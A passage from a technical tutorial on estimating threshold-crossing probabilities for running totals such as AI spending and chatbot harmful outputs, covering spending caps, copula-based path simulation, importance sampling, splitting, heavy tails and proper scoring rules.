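Redrawing the level within a path removes most of the uncertainty about it from the simulation, although the forecaster believes it is still included. The average of twelve separate draws has a standard deviation of 15/√12 = 4.3 instead of 15.

The mistake shows up in the correlation between two months, measured across the simulated paths. The correlation should be 15²/(15² + 30²) = 0.2, but it is zero if the code redraws the level every month. Checking the months one at a time won't reveal the mistake, since each has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 33.5 with or without it.

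Ecologists face the same choice when they estimate the chance that an animal population dies out. In *Incorporating parametric uncertainty into population viability analysis models*, McGowan, Runge and Larson (2011) drew the uncertain parameters in the outer loop, once for each simulated future, and the year-to-year variation in the inner loop. For the piping plover, a threatened North American shorebird, this gave a much higher estimated extinction risk than simulations that ignored parameter uncertainty. *Seabird meta-Population Viability Model (mPVA) methods* also describes drawing the parameters first and then simulating 100 years, with a correlation of 0.67 between deviations in neighbouring years.

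Redrawing is correct for a quantity that changes every period. In one of its sensitivity analyses, *Conservation Strategies for Orangutans* picks new parameter values every year to represent conditions that change randomly over time. Some quantities change less often. A chatbot's rate of harmful outputs may stay the same until the developer releases a new version, so the simulation should draw the release dates in step 2 and a new rate at each release.

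### How a cap changes the event

A response to the running total makes later increments depend on the whole path so far. Suppose a team has a budget of 400 for four months and would use 90, 120, 130 and 140 if nothing restrained it. The table shows its running total under three rules:

| Month | Wanted use | No limit | Hard limit at 400 | Use halved once the total passes 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
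| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 120 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 130 | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| 4 | 140 | 480 | 400 | 410 |

With no limit, the team exceeds its budget of 400 by 80. If it halves its use in the last month, it still exceeds the budget by 10. Under the hard limit, the service stops partway through month 4 and the total is exactly 400, so use can still reach the threshold but cannot exceed it.

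The team mainly wants to know how likely it is to lose the service before the end of the fourth month, which is the chance that *wanted* use reaches 400 before then. Neither probability now measures this, so the simulation has to keep two running totals, one of wanted use and one of actual spending. The gap between them, 80 on this path, is the work that didn't get done.

Real limits also take effect late. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert sends a notification while traffic continues, whereas a hard limit makes further requests fail. Enforcement of the hard limit isn't instantaneous, so spending can slightly exceed it. On ChatGPT plans for organisations, OpenAI also lets a task finish slightly over a user's monthly limit. Google's spending caps on its Gemini models take effect after a delay of about 10 minutes, and customers pay for what they use in the meantime, according to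 Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

A firm that spends $100,000 a month at a steady pace spends about $23 in 10 minutes. If a faulty agent is spending a hundred times as fast, it spends $2,300 in that time. A hard limit set at the threshold may therefore reduce only the size of the overshoot and leave the chance of exceeding the threshold almost unchanged. To lower that chance, the firm has to set the limit below the threshold, as Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* recommends.

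Two other rules in that document affect a simulation. Google's caps generally count estimated costs at list price, so a firm with a 20% discount and a cap of $10,000 would lose the service when its real bill was about $8,000. If a manager lifts a cap after it has taken effect, the cap doesn't trigger again that month unless someone raises its amount. If managers lift the cap half the time, half of the simulated paths that hit it should continue without a cap until the month ends.

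A monthly cap can make an annual overrun less likely without ruling it out. In the example with the uncertain level, suppose the firm can't spend more than 130 in any month. The probability of an overrun falls from 16.8% to about 7%, but an overrun is still possible because twelve months at the cap would cost 1,560. To rule one out, the monthly cap could be no higher than 1,400/12, or about 116.7.

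### Caps on individual employees

Uber limits spending on each coding tool to $1,500 a month. Spending on one tool doesn't reduce the allowance for another, and employees can ask to exceed the limit (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*).

The effect of such a rule depends on how unequal the spending is. Suppose 90 employees would each spend $300 a month and 10 would each spend $4,000, or $67,000 in total. With a limit of $1,500 per person, the total is $42,000. If the heavy users divide their work equally between two tools with separate limits, they can spend $3,000 each and the total is $57,000. A simulation that tracked only the average employee, who spends $670, would show no effect from the limit.

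Limits on AI use can change during the forecast period. Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* in June that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard of the heaviest users. Tilo (2026) reported in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* that Apple lowered its cap in November. A full-year forecast should include the chance that management introduces, tightens or abandons a cap, preferably with a probability that depends on the running total.

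### Throttling and changes in users' behaviour

*Throttling* slows requests down instead of stopping them. Suppose a vendor's rate limit allows 120 units a month, and a team wants to use 100, 150 and 100 over three months. If delayed work carries over to the next month, the team uses 100, 120 and 120, with 10 units still to do. If users give up on delayed work, the team uses 100, 120 and 100. The simulation needs to track a backlog only in the first case.

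Throttling may also weaken as use grows. According to Stephen and Babar, Google automatically moves customers to higher rate limits and larger monthly quotas as they use more and build up a payment history. A simulation that kept today's limits for the whole year would therefore understate spending on the fastest-growing paths, which are the most likely to cross the threshold.

Users respond to limits too. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026), citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that some workers write early drafts in Microsoft 365 Copilot because it doesn't count against their token budgets, then move to paid tools such as Claude for harder work. Spending counted against the budget can therefore fall by more than AI use does.

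A limit announced in advance can also raise spending before it takes effect. Suppose a team spends 100 a month and learns in May that it will be limited to 80 from July. If engineers hurry to finish large projects and spend 130 in June, the extra 30 cancels the savings of July and half of August. A simulation that only applied the limit from July would miss the June increase.

The vendor's billing method can affect the overshoot. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a prepaid account that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, set up for his coding agent. The account charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, and one weekend's coding cost him $1,000. If such an account starts at zero, $2,300 of use leads to $3,000 of charges, which exceeds a $2,500 limit on charges even though use is still below $2,500. Many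 of Jenkins's employees have limits and must ask for approval, but he has neither restriction, so a simulation of Maxio's bill would have to treat him separately.

### A patch after the first harmful outputs

Responding to harm can reduce the chance of exceeding the threshold far more than it reduces the average total. The chatbot in the previous section had an unknown rate of harmful outputs, with an average of 20 in 13 weeks and a 5.0% chance of more than 40. Suppose the company patches it immediately after the tenth harmful output, and the patch prevents half of later ones. The simulation counts each harmful output after the tenth with a probability of 50%.

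The patch lowers the expected number of harmful outputs only from 20 to about 15, but it cuts the chance of more than 40 from 5.0% to 0.13%. It has no effect on paths with ten or fewer outputs. On a path that would otherwise reach 41, the tenth output occurs around the fourth week, so the patch affects three-quarters of the total.

This result depends on the patch working. If it has only a 50% chance of working, the chance of more than 40 harmful outputs is 0.5 × 5.0% + 0.5 × 0.13% = 2.6%, about twenty times the 0.13% for a patch that is certain to work. The simulation should therefore draw once per path whether the patch works, and also draw how long the company takes to notice the problem and release the patch. The time step also has to be short, because monthly steps can't represent a patch that arrives within a week.

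### Forecasting software that returns separate periods

Many firms get their forecasts from software, and whether they can simulate paths from a forecast depends on the form of the output. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed pretrained forecasting models and found that two-thirds return only a single number or a fitted distribution for each period. Others return quantiles, typically the levels that the amount has a 10%, 20%, ..., 90% chance of staying below. None of these outputs includes the dependence between periods, so the forecaster has to add it.

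Baron and colleagues compared three ways of producing paths from models that forecast each period separately:

- **Marginal-only sampling.** This needs only one run of the model.
- **Step-by-step sampling.** The code draws the first period's amount, adds it to the record as if it had happened, runs the model again to forecast the second period, and so on.
- **A Gaussian copula.** The model runs once, and the copula supplies the dependence.

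Step-by-step sampling gives realistic dependence between steps but is slow. Simulating 10,000 twelve-month paths takes about 120,000 model runs. Baron and colleagues tested the methods with three models, Chronos-Bolt, TiRex and TimesFM, on public collections of economic, tourism and other series. On one collection of daily series, the copula was 3.7 times as fast as step-by-step sampling with Chronos-Bolt, 72.4 times with TiRex and 100.4 times with TimesFM.

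Dependence between periods was generally at least as realistic in the copula's paths as in those sampled step by step. Surprisingly, the copula's forecasts for individual periods were often better too. Baron and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors in step-by-step sampling, where later draws build on any errors in the first ones. For one series that had risen in nearly a straight line, many of the step-by-step paths stopped rising or suddenly grew exponentially.

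Compounding errors are especially harmful for a running total, because a few runaway paths can account for most of the threshold crossings. But step-by-step sampling lets the code apply a cap or a patch before the model forecasts the next period, so later forecasts reflect the response. With a copula, the forecaster needs a separate rule to add the response to finished paths. Baron and colleagues didn't test this advantage of step-by-step sampling.

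A trend can also inflate their estimate of the dependence, because they use the correlation between neighbouring values of the series itself. For spending that rises steadily from 10 to 60, as in the earlier example, that correlation is exactly 1 (the earlier formula gave 0.6). The copula would then make all months high or low together, and the chance of reaching 1,400 in the budget example would be 28.9%. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the correlation between past forecast errors, which is safer.

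### How much a simple copula improves the paths

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, isolated the effect of dependence by giving every method the same set of values for each period, so that the methods differed only in which values they joined into a path. On 14 forecasting tasks, adding dependence over time improved a score for the relation between periods by about 20% and a score for the whole path by less than 3%, compared with joining values independently. Assuming a fixed, strong persistence gave much of the gain, so even a rough estimate of the correlation is useful. Choi and colleagues warn that past dependence may not last, and they didn't test whether the better paths led to better decisions.

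Yao and colleagues scored forecasts of totals on 94 tasks. On their scale, a simple baseline that repeats the previous season's values scores 0, and higher scores are better. Google's TimesFM-3 scored 0.503 on the total over the horizon with independent draws and 0.505 with all periods perfectly dependent. PathFM, which Yao and colleagues built to generate whole paths directly, scored 0.538. They also designed the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

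Dependence can still matter for thresholds even though the first two scores are nearly tied. The score measures the whole distribution of the total, most of which lies far from any particular threshold. In the budget example, the same switch makes an overrun more than ten times as likely.

NeuralForecast, a software package from Nixtla, can join forecasts for individual periods into whole paths. It uses either a Gaussian copula or the *Schaake shuffle*, which gives each simulated path the same pattern of high and low ranks as one stretch of the past record. Nixtla's example estimates the probability that an airline carries more than 5,800 passengers in total over twelve months. Nixtla checks the dependence between months by comparing two measures with the historical record: the rank correlation between neighbouring months and the longest run of months above their medians.

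### Tails beyond the last quantile

Quantiles from 10% to 90% leave out the highest and lowest 10% of outcomes, so a simulation has to assume how extreme those months can be. Perez-Diaz and colleagues call it unreliable to extrapolate from such quantiles to the 99% quantile, the level that a month has a 1% chance of exceeding.

Yao and colleagues build paths from quantiles and make the common assumption that no values lie beyond the outer quantiles. Suppose each month's total is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and the highest quantile used is the 90% quantile, which is 138.4. The simulated total for twelve months then cannot exceed 12 × 138.4 = 1,661, so the estimated chance of reaching a budget of 1,700 is zero. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring months, the true chance is 2.4%. The assumption also lowers the estimates for smaller budgets.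 If the months are independent, the estimated chance of reaching 1,400 falls from 2.7% to about 1%.

Baron and colleagues let the probability decay exponentially beyond the last quantile. This is more realistic, but the decay rate is still an assumption. If the chance of exceeding a level halves every 10 units, one month in a hundred exceeds 172; if it halves every 20 units, one in a hundred exceeds 205. A forecaster who cares about extreme months should request higher quantiles from the software, if it can produce them, or run the simulation with more than one assumption about the tail.

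### How many paths to simulate

Even with a correct model, the share of simulated paths that cross varies by chance from one run to the next. If the true probability under the model is $p$ and the $N$ paths are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For small probabilities, the error relative to $p$ is more informative. Dividing by $p$ gives $\sqrt{(1-p)/(Np)}$. Setting this equal to a desired relative error $r$ and solving for $N$ gives

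$$N = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

Estimating a probability of 1% with a relative standard error of 10% takes 0.99/(0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900 simulated paths, of which about 99 will cross the threshold. The estimate will then usually be within two standard errors of the true value, or between 0.8% and 1.2%.

| Probability of crossing | Paths for a relative error of 10% | Paths for a relative error of 5% |
|---|---|---|
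| 20% | 400 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 7,600 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 39,600 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 399,600 |

Since $p$ is unknown, the forecaster can first run 1,000 paths and use the resulting estimate of $p$ to choose $N$. For much smaller probabilities, methods designed for rare events need far fewer paths than ordinary simulation.

Published tests often generate too few paths to estimate small probabilities. Baron and colleagues generated 10 paths per series and Yao and colleagues 32, so the smallest nonzero probabilities they could report for a single forecast are 10% and 3%. Nixtla's documentation mentions 500 paths, which would give a relative error of 44% for a 1% probability. Computing time is rarely the obstacle. PathFM generates 32 paths in about 52 milliseconds on one graphics processor, so the 9,900 paths needed to reduce that error to 10% would take about 16 seconds.

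To estimate how much a cap helps, a forecaster should use the same simulated demand with and without the cap, as in the four-month example. With 1,000 separate paths for each case, the difference between 16.8% and 7% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Using the same 1,000 demand paths for both cases reduces the standard error to 0.9 points, because much of the chance variation cancels.

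Simulating more paths reduces only this random error. Yao and colleagues split the expected squared error into the square of the model's own error and the random variation, which shrinks as the number of paths grows. A million paths from the faulty code that redraws the level every month would give 4.3%, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, even though the correct answer is 16.8%.

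## Estimating crossings too rare for ordinary simulation

Counting simulated crossings gives poor estimates when crossings are rare. Suppose a total follows a normal distribution and the threshold is four standard deviations above its mean, which gives a crossing probability of 0.0032%. A run of 10,000 paths then has a 73% chance of containing no crossings, which gives an estimate of zero. A single crossing gives an estimate of 0.01%, about three times the true value, so the run can't produce an estimate close to it.

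The earlier formula gives about 3.2 million paths for a relative standard error of 10%. A computer can draw that many normal totals in seconds, but generating and classifying that many language model responses takes far more computation. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces the two main families of faster methods, importance sampling and splitting, to the 1950s.

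### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution, under which crossings are common, and gives each crossing a weight that corrects for the change. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds its mean. Instead of drawing $z$ from a normal distribution with mean 0, we draw it from one with mean 4, so about half the draws reach the threshold. The weight is the original density at $z$ divided by the new one:

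$$w(z) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{e^{-(z-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4z}$$

The estimate is the average weight over all draws, with draws below 4 counting as zero. It is correct on average because multiplying the new density by the weight gives back the original density.

Suppose the first four draws are 3.2, 4.1, 4.6 and 3.8. The two that cross the threshold, 4.1 and 4.6, have weights of $e^{-8.4} = 0.000225$ and $e^{-10.4} = 0.000030$. Dividing their sum by four gives an estimate of 0.0064%, which is twice the true value but already the right order of magnitude.

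To find how many draws we need, we calculate the average squared weight of a draw, again counting non-crossings as zero. For a standard normal $Z$, this is $e^{16} \times P(Z \ge 8)$, or about $5.5 \times 10^{-9}$. That is 5.5 times the square of the true probability, so the variance of one draw is 4.5 times that square. For a relative error of 10%, we therefore need about $4.5/0.01 = 450$ draws.

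The result depends on how far we move the mean:

| New mean, in standard deviations | Draws for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain simulation) | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 5,300 |
| 4 (the threshold) | 450 |
| 6 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 1.1 million |

Moving the mean too far puts most draws well above the threshold, where the weights are tiny. Nearly all the probability comes from the rare draws just above the threshold. A run that misses them gives an estimate that is far too low, often with a small standard error that makes it look precise.

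The ideal distribution to sample from is the distribution of paths given that they cross the threshold. Every draw would then have the same weight, equal to the probability we want, so one draw would be enough. But calculating that weight requires already knowing the probability, as *Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks* (2008) explains, so in practice we look for an approximation to the ideal distribution.

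When the months share a cause of variation, a good approximation has to change that cause too. In the budget simulation with an uncertain level, the annual total had a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of 208, so a threshold four standard deviations above the mean is 2,031. The level accounts for 75% of the total's variance, so it should provide the same share of the shift. We raise the average level from 100 to 152 and add 17.3 to each month's separate variation. About 450 paths are again enough. If we shift only the monthly variation, even the best shift takes about 890,000 paths.

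### Harmful responses from a language model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model responds harmfully to a given query. They sampled responses from an altered copy of the model that was more likely to respond harmfully, then weighted each response to correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one-thousandth of a harmful response. As with the normal distribution, a stronger alteration produces more harmful responses but can make the weights too uneven, so they searched for an alteration that kept the variance of the estimate low.

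One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks. For comparison, it sampled 10,000 responses to each query from each original model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable response, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. Over 10,000 sampled responses per query, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them.

Importance sampling generally matched plain sampling's estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues report that 500 responses are enough for importance sampling to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, plain sampling with 500 responses would find no harmful response 95% of the time.

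The match is weaker evidence for the rarest behaviour. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the comparison sample contains only one harmful response on average, so its estimate has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise. Their comparison also left out queries for which plain sampling found no harmful responses, 82% of the total for Olmo-3-7B.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful output. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 versions, the average probability would be at least 0.19/26, or about 0.7%, which is almost 8,000 times the estimate for the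 original wording. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the total number of harmful outputs, though estimates for many queries can be used in the extrapolation to deployment that Jones and colleagues proposed.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models. It also depends on the judge, another model that classifies the responses. If the judge wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 harmless responses as harmful and the true rate is one in a million, the estimate will be about 100 times too high, however many responses we sample. The experiments covered single questions to models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to longer conversations, which would also require a model of how users reply.

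### Splitting

*Splitting* leaves the distribution unchanged and uses more computing time on paths already approaching the threshold. We choose intermediate levels and estimate the chance of reaching each one from the one before. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a simple fixed-level version that saves a checkpoint whenever a path reaches the next level.

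Suppose a chatbot's threshold is 400 harmful outputs in a quarter, with intermediate levels at 100, 200 and 300. We start 1,000 paths, and 90 of them reach 100 by the horizon. We start the next 1,000 from those 90 checkpoints, and continue in the same way:

| From | To | Paths that succeed, out of 1,000 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 120 | 12% |
| 200 | 300 | 80 | 8% |
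| 300 | 400 | 110 | 11% |

The estimated probability is 0.09 × 0.12 × 0.08 × 0.11, or about 1 in 10,500. If restarted paths are independent and have the same chance of success from every checkpoint, the relative error is about 19%. Plain simulation would need about 280,000 paths for the same precision, compared with 4,000 here.

A checkpoint must contain everything that affects the future, such as the week, the running total, any unexpired jailbreak and the outputs that may still trigger others. A path that reaches 100 in week 3 is much more likely to reach 200 than one that reaches 100 in week 12. Such differences between checkpoints make the true error larger than the simple formula gives.

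The number of copies matters too. If one path in ten reaches the next level, making ten copies of each successful path keeps the number of paths steady. With five copies, the number halves at every level and the paths may die out, while with twenty it doubles and the simulation soon takes too much computation. Paul Glasserman and colleagues recommended keeping the number stable in a 1999 analysis, according to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026). When nobody knows where to put the levels, adaptive versions of the algorithm can set them. These versions, such as the one in *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), repeatedly discard the paths that have made the least progress and replace them with copies of the others.

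Splitting works badly if the rare event happens at the start of the path. Suppose a chatbot crosses the threshold only if its unknown rate of harmful outputs is in the top 0.01% of possible values. There is a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 paths has such a rate, and copying those paths can't create one. The forecaster can draw high rates more often and weight them, as in importance sampling. Alternatively, the algorithm can make random changes to the copies, including their rates, and keep only changes that leave the path at or above the current level.

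*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting with random changes on three very small language models. It estimates the chance that a particular token would be the model's top choice after a random input, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It changes the numbers inside the model from which the next token is calculated, rather than the input text.

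Importance sampling over input texts often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no text that produced them. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal numbers avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting had less bias, though its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its estimates were far too low because it sampled the internal numbers from a fitted distribution that didn't match the real one.

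The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in a sample of that size, so its reference value has a relative error of about 50%. A single token is also not a harmful response, so the test shows more about the methods than about the safety of deployed models.

### One very large increment

A normally distributed total usually reaches a high threshold because many increments are moderately high. For example, suppose twelve independent months each have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. If their total reaches four standard deviations above its mean, each month is typically about 35 above average. Amounts have *heavy tails* if their chance of exceeding a high level falls more slowly than exponentially as the level rises. Their total usually reaches a very high threshold because one increment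 is enormous instead, as in the earlier example of an agent stuck in a loop.

For two amounts $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a threshold $x$, Foss and Richards show this by splitting the probability into parts:

$$P(X_1+X_2>x) = P(X_1>x) + P(X_2>x) - P(\text{both}>x) + P(\text{neither}>x,\ \text{but the sum is})$$

Suppose the amounts are independent, and each exceeds any level $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^2$. For a threshold of 100, the first two terms are 0.01% each. The chance that both exceed 100 is one in 100 million. The last term is 0.0009%, so the total is 0.0209%, only about 4% more than twice the chance for one amount. The same reasoning supports the earlier shortcut of multiplying the chance for one month by the number of months when the threshold is very high.

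The shortcut can badly underestimate the probability when the threshold is only moderately high. Suppose a firm usually spends about 100 a month, and the chance that a month's spending exceeds a high level $x$ is $(30/x)^2$. For an annual threshold of 2,000, the shortcut gives 12 × (30/2,000)², or 0.27%. But eleven ordinary months usually total about 1,100, so one month above 900 is enough to cross the threshold. Replacing 2,000 with 900 in the formula gives 1.3%, about five times as much. For a threshold of 20,000, the same correction raises the estimate by only about 12%.

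The months don't have to be independent. Yuen and Yin (2011), in *Asymptotic results for tail probabilities of sums of dependent heavy-tailed random variables*, prove that the rule still holds if very high amounts in other months multiply the chance of a very high amount in a given month by no more than a fixed factor. The rule therefore still holds for very high thresholds when the months share a cause with a limited effect, such as a possible 20% price rise, as long as the monthly forecasts include it. It fails when a faulty default setting could make every month's bill enormous, because all the months can then be extreme together.

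The size of the error depends on the tail of the monthly distribution. Suppose two months are always equal and follow a log-normal distribution with a geometric standard deviation of 2. Their total reaches the threshold when each month reaches half of it. If the threshold is 8 times the monthly median, the total is 17 times as likely to reach it as one month alone. At 64 times the median, the ratio is about 290, and it keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the months were independent, the ratio would approach 2.

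### Simulating every month except the largest

Shifting the mean works poorly for heavy tails because raising every month's average creates years with twelve fairly high months, whereas a real crossing usually has eleven ordinary months and one enormous one. The usual way to shift a distribution, *exponential twisting*, multiplies its density by a growing exponential. With a heavy tail, the product integrates to infinity, so it isn't a probability distribution. *State-dependent Importance Sampling for Estimating Expectations of Functionals* (2022) reports that no fixed change of distribution is fully efficient for some of these rare events. Importance sampling can still work if the distribution of each increment depends on how far the running total is from the threshold.

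*Conditional simulation* is simpler. We simulate eleven months and calculate exactly the chance that the twelfth is the largest and takes the total past the threshold. Any of the twelve months is equally likely to be the largest, so we multiply by twelve. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the chance that one month exceeds $x$, $S_{n-1}$ the total of the simulated months and $M_{n-1}$ the largest of them. For independent months with the same distribution,

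$$P(S_n > b) = n \times \text{average of } \bar F\big(\max(b - S_{n-1},\ M_{n-1})\big)$$

Suppose eleven simulated months cost a total of 1,100 and the largest cost 150. To exceed a threshold of 2,000, the twelfth month must cost more than 900, so the path contributes 12 × (30/900)², or 1.3%. If another path has a total of 1,250 and a largest month of 300, the twelfth must cost more than 750, and the path contributes 1.9%. The estimate is the average of these contributions, so every path provides information, even if none of its simulated months is unusual. For a threshold of 20,000, the contributions of these two paths would differ by less than 2%, whereas plain simulation would need more than 3 million paths to reach a relative error of 10%.

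*Exact and Efficient Simulation of Tail Probabilities of Heavy-Tailed Infinite Series* (Hult, Juneja and Murthy, 2016) extends this method to infinite sums and notes that earlier comparisons found it more accurate than importance sampling. If the months share a cause and are independent given that cause, we can draw the cause first and then apply the formula using the months' distribution given the cause. If a crossing requires an extreme value of the cause, we also need importance sampling for the cause.

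Cossette and colleagues adapted the idea to months that depend on one another through an Archimedean copula. They calculate the exact chance that the largest month exceeds the threshold by itself, then simulate only the cases where the total exceeds it but no single month does. In those cases, the largest month must cost more than the threshold divided by the number of months, so for a threshold of 2,000 and twelve months, it must cost between about 167 and 2,000. They prove that the relative error of most of their estimators stays bounded as the threshold rises.

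### The chance that the model is wrong

All these methods reduce sampling error, but they can't correct the model. For twelve independent normal months, a threshold four standard deviations above the mean is 1,616, and 450 weighted draws give the probability to within about 10%. The table shows what happens to the true probability if the months are correlated, with the correlation fading as before:

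| Correlation of neighbouring months | Chance of reaching 1,616 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0032% |
| 0.3 | 0.13% |
| 0.8 | 5.0% |

If the correlation is really 0.8, the precise estimate is about 1,600 times too low. Coding errors can make estimates even less accurate at high thresholds. In the simulation with an uncertain level, the chance of reaching 2,031 is 0.0032%, but code that mistakenly redraws the level every month would estimate it at less than one in a trillion.

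Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the probability that a calculation gives from the probability of the event. Let $X$ be the event and $A$ the statement that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The calculation gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of a crossing if the model's assumptions hold. Suppose the simulated probability is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the simulation omits an important shared cause, such as a jailbreak that spreads between users. If the probability of a crossing is 50% in that case, the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.5%. This is about 5,000 times the simulated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible omission, so lowering the simulated figure to one in a billion would barely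 change the total.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite audits that found errors in around 88% of working spreadsheets, though many of these errors may not affect the result.

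If an estimate of one in a million is flawed, the true probability can be much higher but at most one in a million lower. A flawed estimate of 40% could be far off in either direction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, since the chance of a mistake in the assessment is much larger than that.

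The forecaster can reduce the remaining risk with a second argument that would fail for different reasons. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. Two simulations that leave out the same jailbreak don't have independent flaws, even if different teams wrote the code. A record of past jailbreaks in similar products would be a better check, because it could reveal the omitted jailbreak.

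## Checking, updating and reporting the estimate

Comparing its past forecasts with what happened is the most direct way to find out whether a model is wrong. But scoring each month separately can't reveal a mistake in the model's assumed dependence between months.

### Identical scores in every month

The *Brier score* is a common way to score a forecast of a yes-or-no event. It equals $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

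Two forecasters predict bills for the small firm whose monthly bill is $10,000 or $20,000. One uses the correct joint distribution, in which January and February match 80% of the time, and the other treats the months as independent. Both give each month a 50% chance of a high bill, so both score 0.25 each month whatever happens, and more data on individual months won't separate their scores. But the first gives a 40% chance that the two-month total reaches $40,000, while the second gives 25%. Scored on that event, they average 0.24 and 0.2625, respectively.

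Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a forecast with perfect marginal distributions but the wrong correlation between periods gets excellent single-period scores. Yet in their practical advice, they recommend single-period scores for totals over a window of time. Their proof about marginal distributions implies that these scores are enough to check the average total, but not the distribution of the total.

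The monthly scores are equal only if both forecasters make all their forecasts at the start. If they forecast February after seeing January's bill, the first gives an 80% chance that February's bill will match January's and scores 0.16 on average, while the second still gives 50% and scores 0.25. Scoring forecasts updated each month is therefore a simple way to test for dependence between neighbouring months, but not for dependence that appears only over longer gaps.

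### Scoring the crossing and the total

A score is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the distribution they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report does worse in expectation (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The Brier score for the crossing is proper, but each year's score gives little evidence about which forecast is better. In the example with an annual budget of 1,400, suppose the true chance of an overrun is 21.4% and a forecaster who assumes independence says 2.7%. In the 79% of years without an overrun, the wrong forecast gets the better score, 0.001 against 0.046. The correct forecast is better by 0.035 on average, but the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 0.153. It would take about 77 independent years for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

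We can learn more about the forecast's accuracy from each year by scoring its predictions of when the total will cross the threshold. The *integrated Brier score* averages the Brier scores for whether the total has crossed by the end of each period. In the earlier table, the chances of having crossed by the end of September, October, November and December were 5%, 15%, 35% and 60%. If the total crosses in November, the four scores are 0.0025, 0.0225, 0.4225 and 0.16, which average 0.15.

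The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the size of the total as well. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws of the total from the forecast, and $y$ is the actual total, then

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second lowers the score for forecasts with more spread, because spread can otherwise only increase that distance. Suppose one forecast consists of three simulated totals, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400, and another of 1,150, 1,200 and 1,250. If the actual total is 1,500, both are 300 away on average, but the wider forecast gets the better (lower) score, 211 against 278. If the actual total is 1,200, the narrower forecast scores better, with 11 against 44.

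In the budget example, the correct forecast of the total has an average CRPS of 142, compared with 159 for the forecast that assumes independence. About 20 independent years are enough to tell the two forecasts apart by the same standard as before.

*Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) proves that applying a proper score to any such transformation of a forecast, including a total, gives another proper score. Scoring the total is not strictly proper for the joint distribution, because different joint distributions can give the same distribution of the total. This hardly matters for a threshold on the total, but for a prepaid balance we should score the running maximum instead.

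The CRPS also gives weight to totals far below the threshold. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) covers ways to emphasise the outcomes that matter most. One is to replace every simulated or actual total below 1,300 with 1,300 before calculating the score. This is also a transformation, so the score stays proper. Scoring only the years with an overrun would not be proper, since a forecaster who always predicted an overrun would do best.

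### Scoring whole paths

The *energy score* has the same form as the CRPS but measures distances between whole paths:

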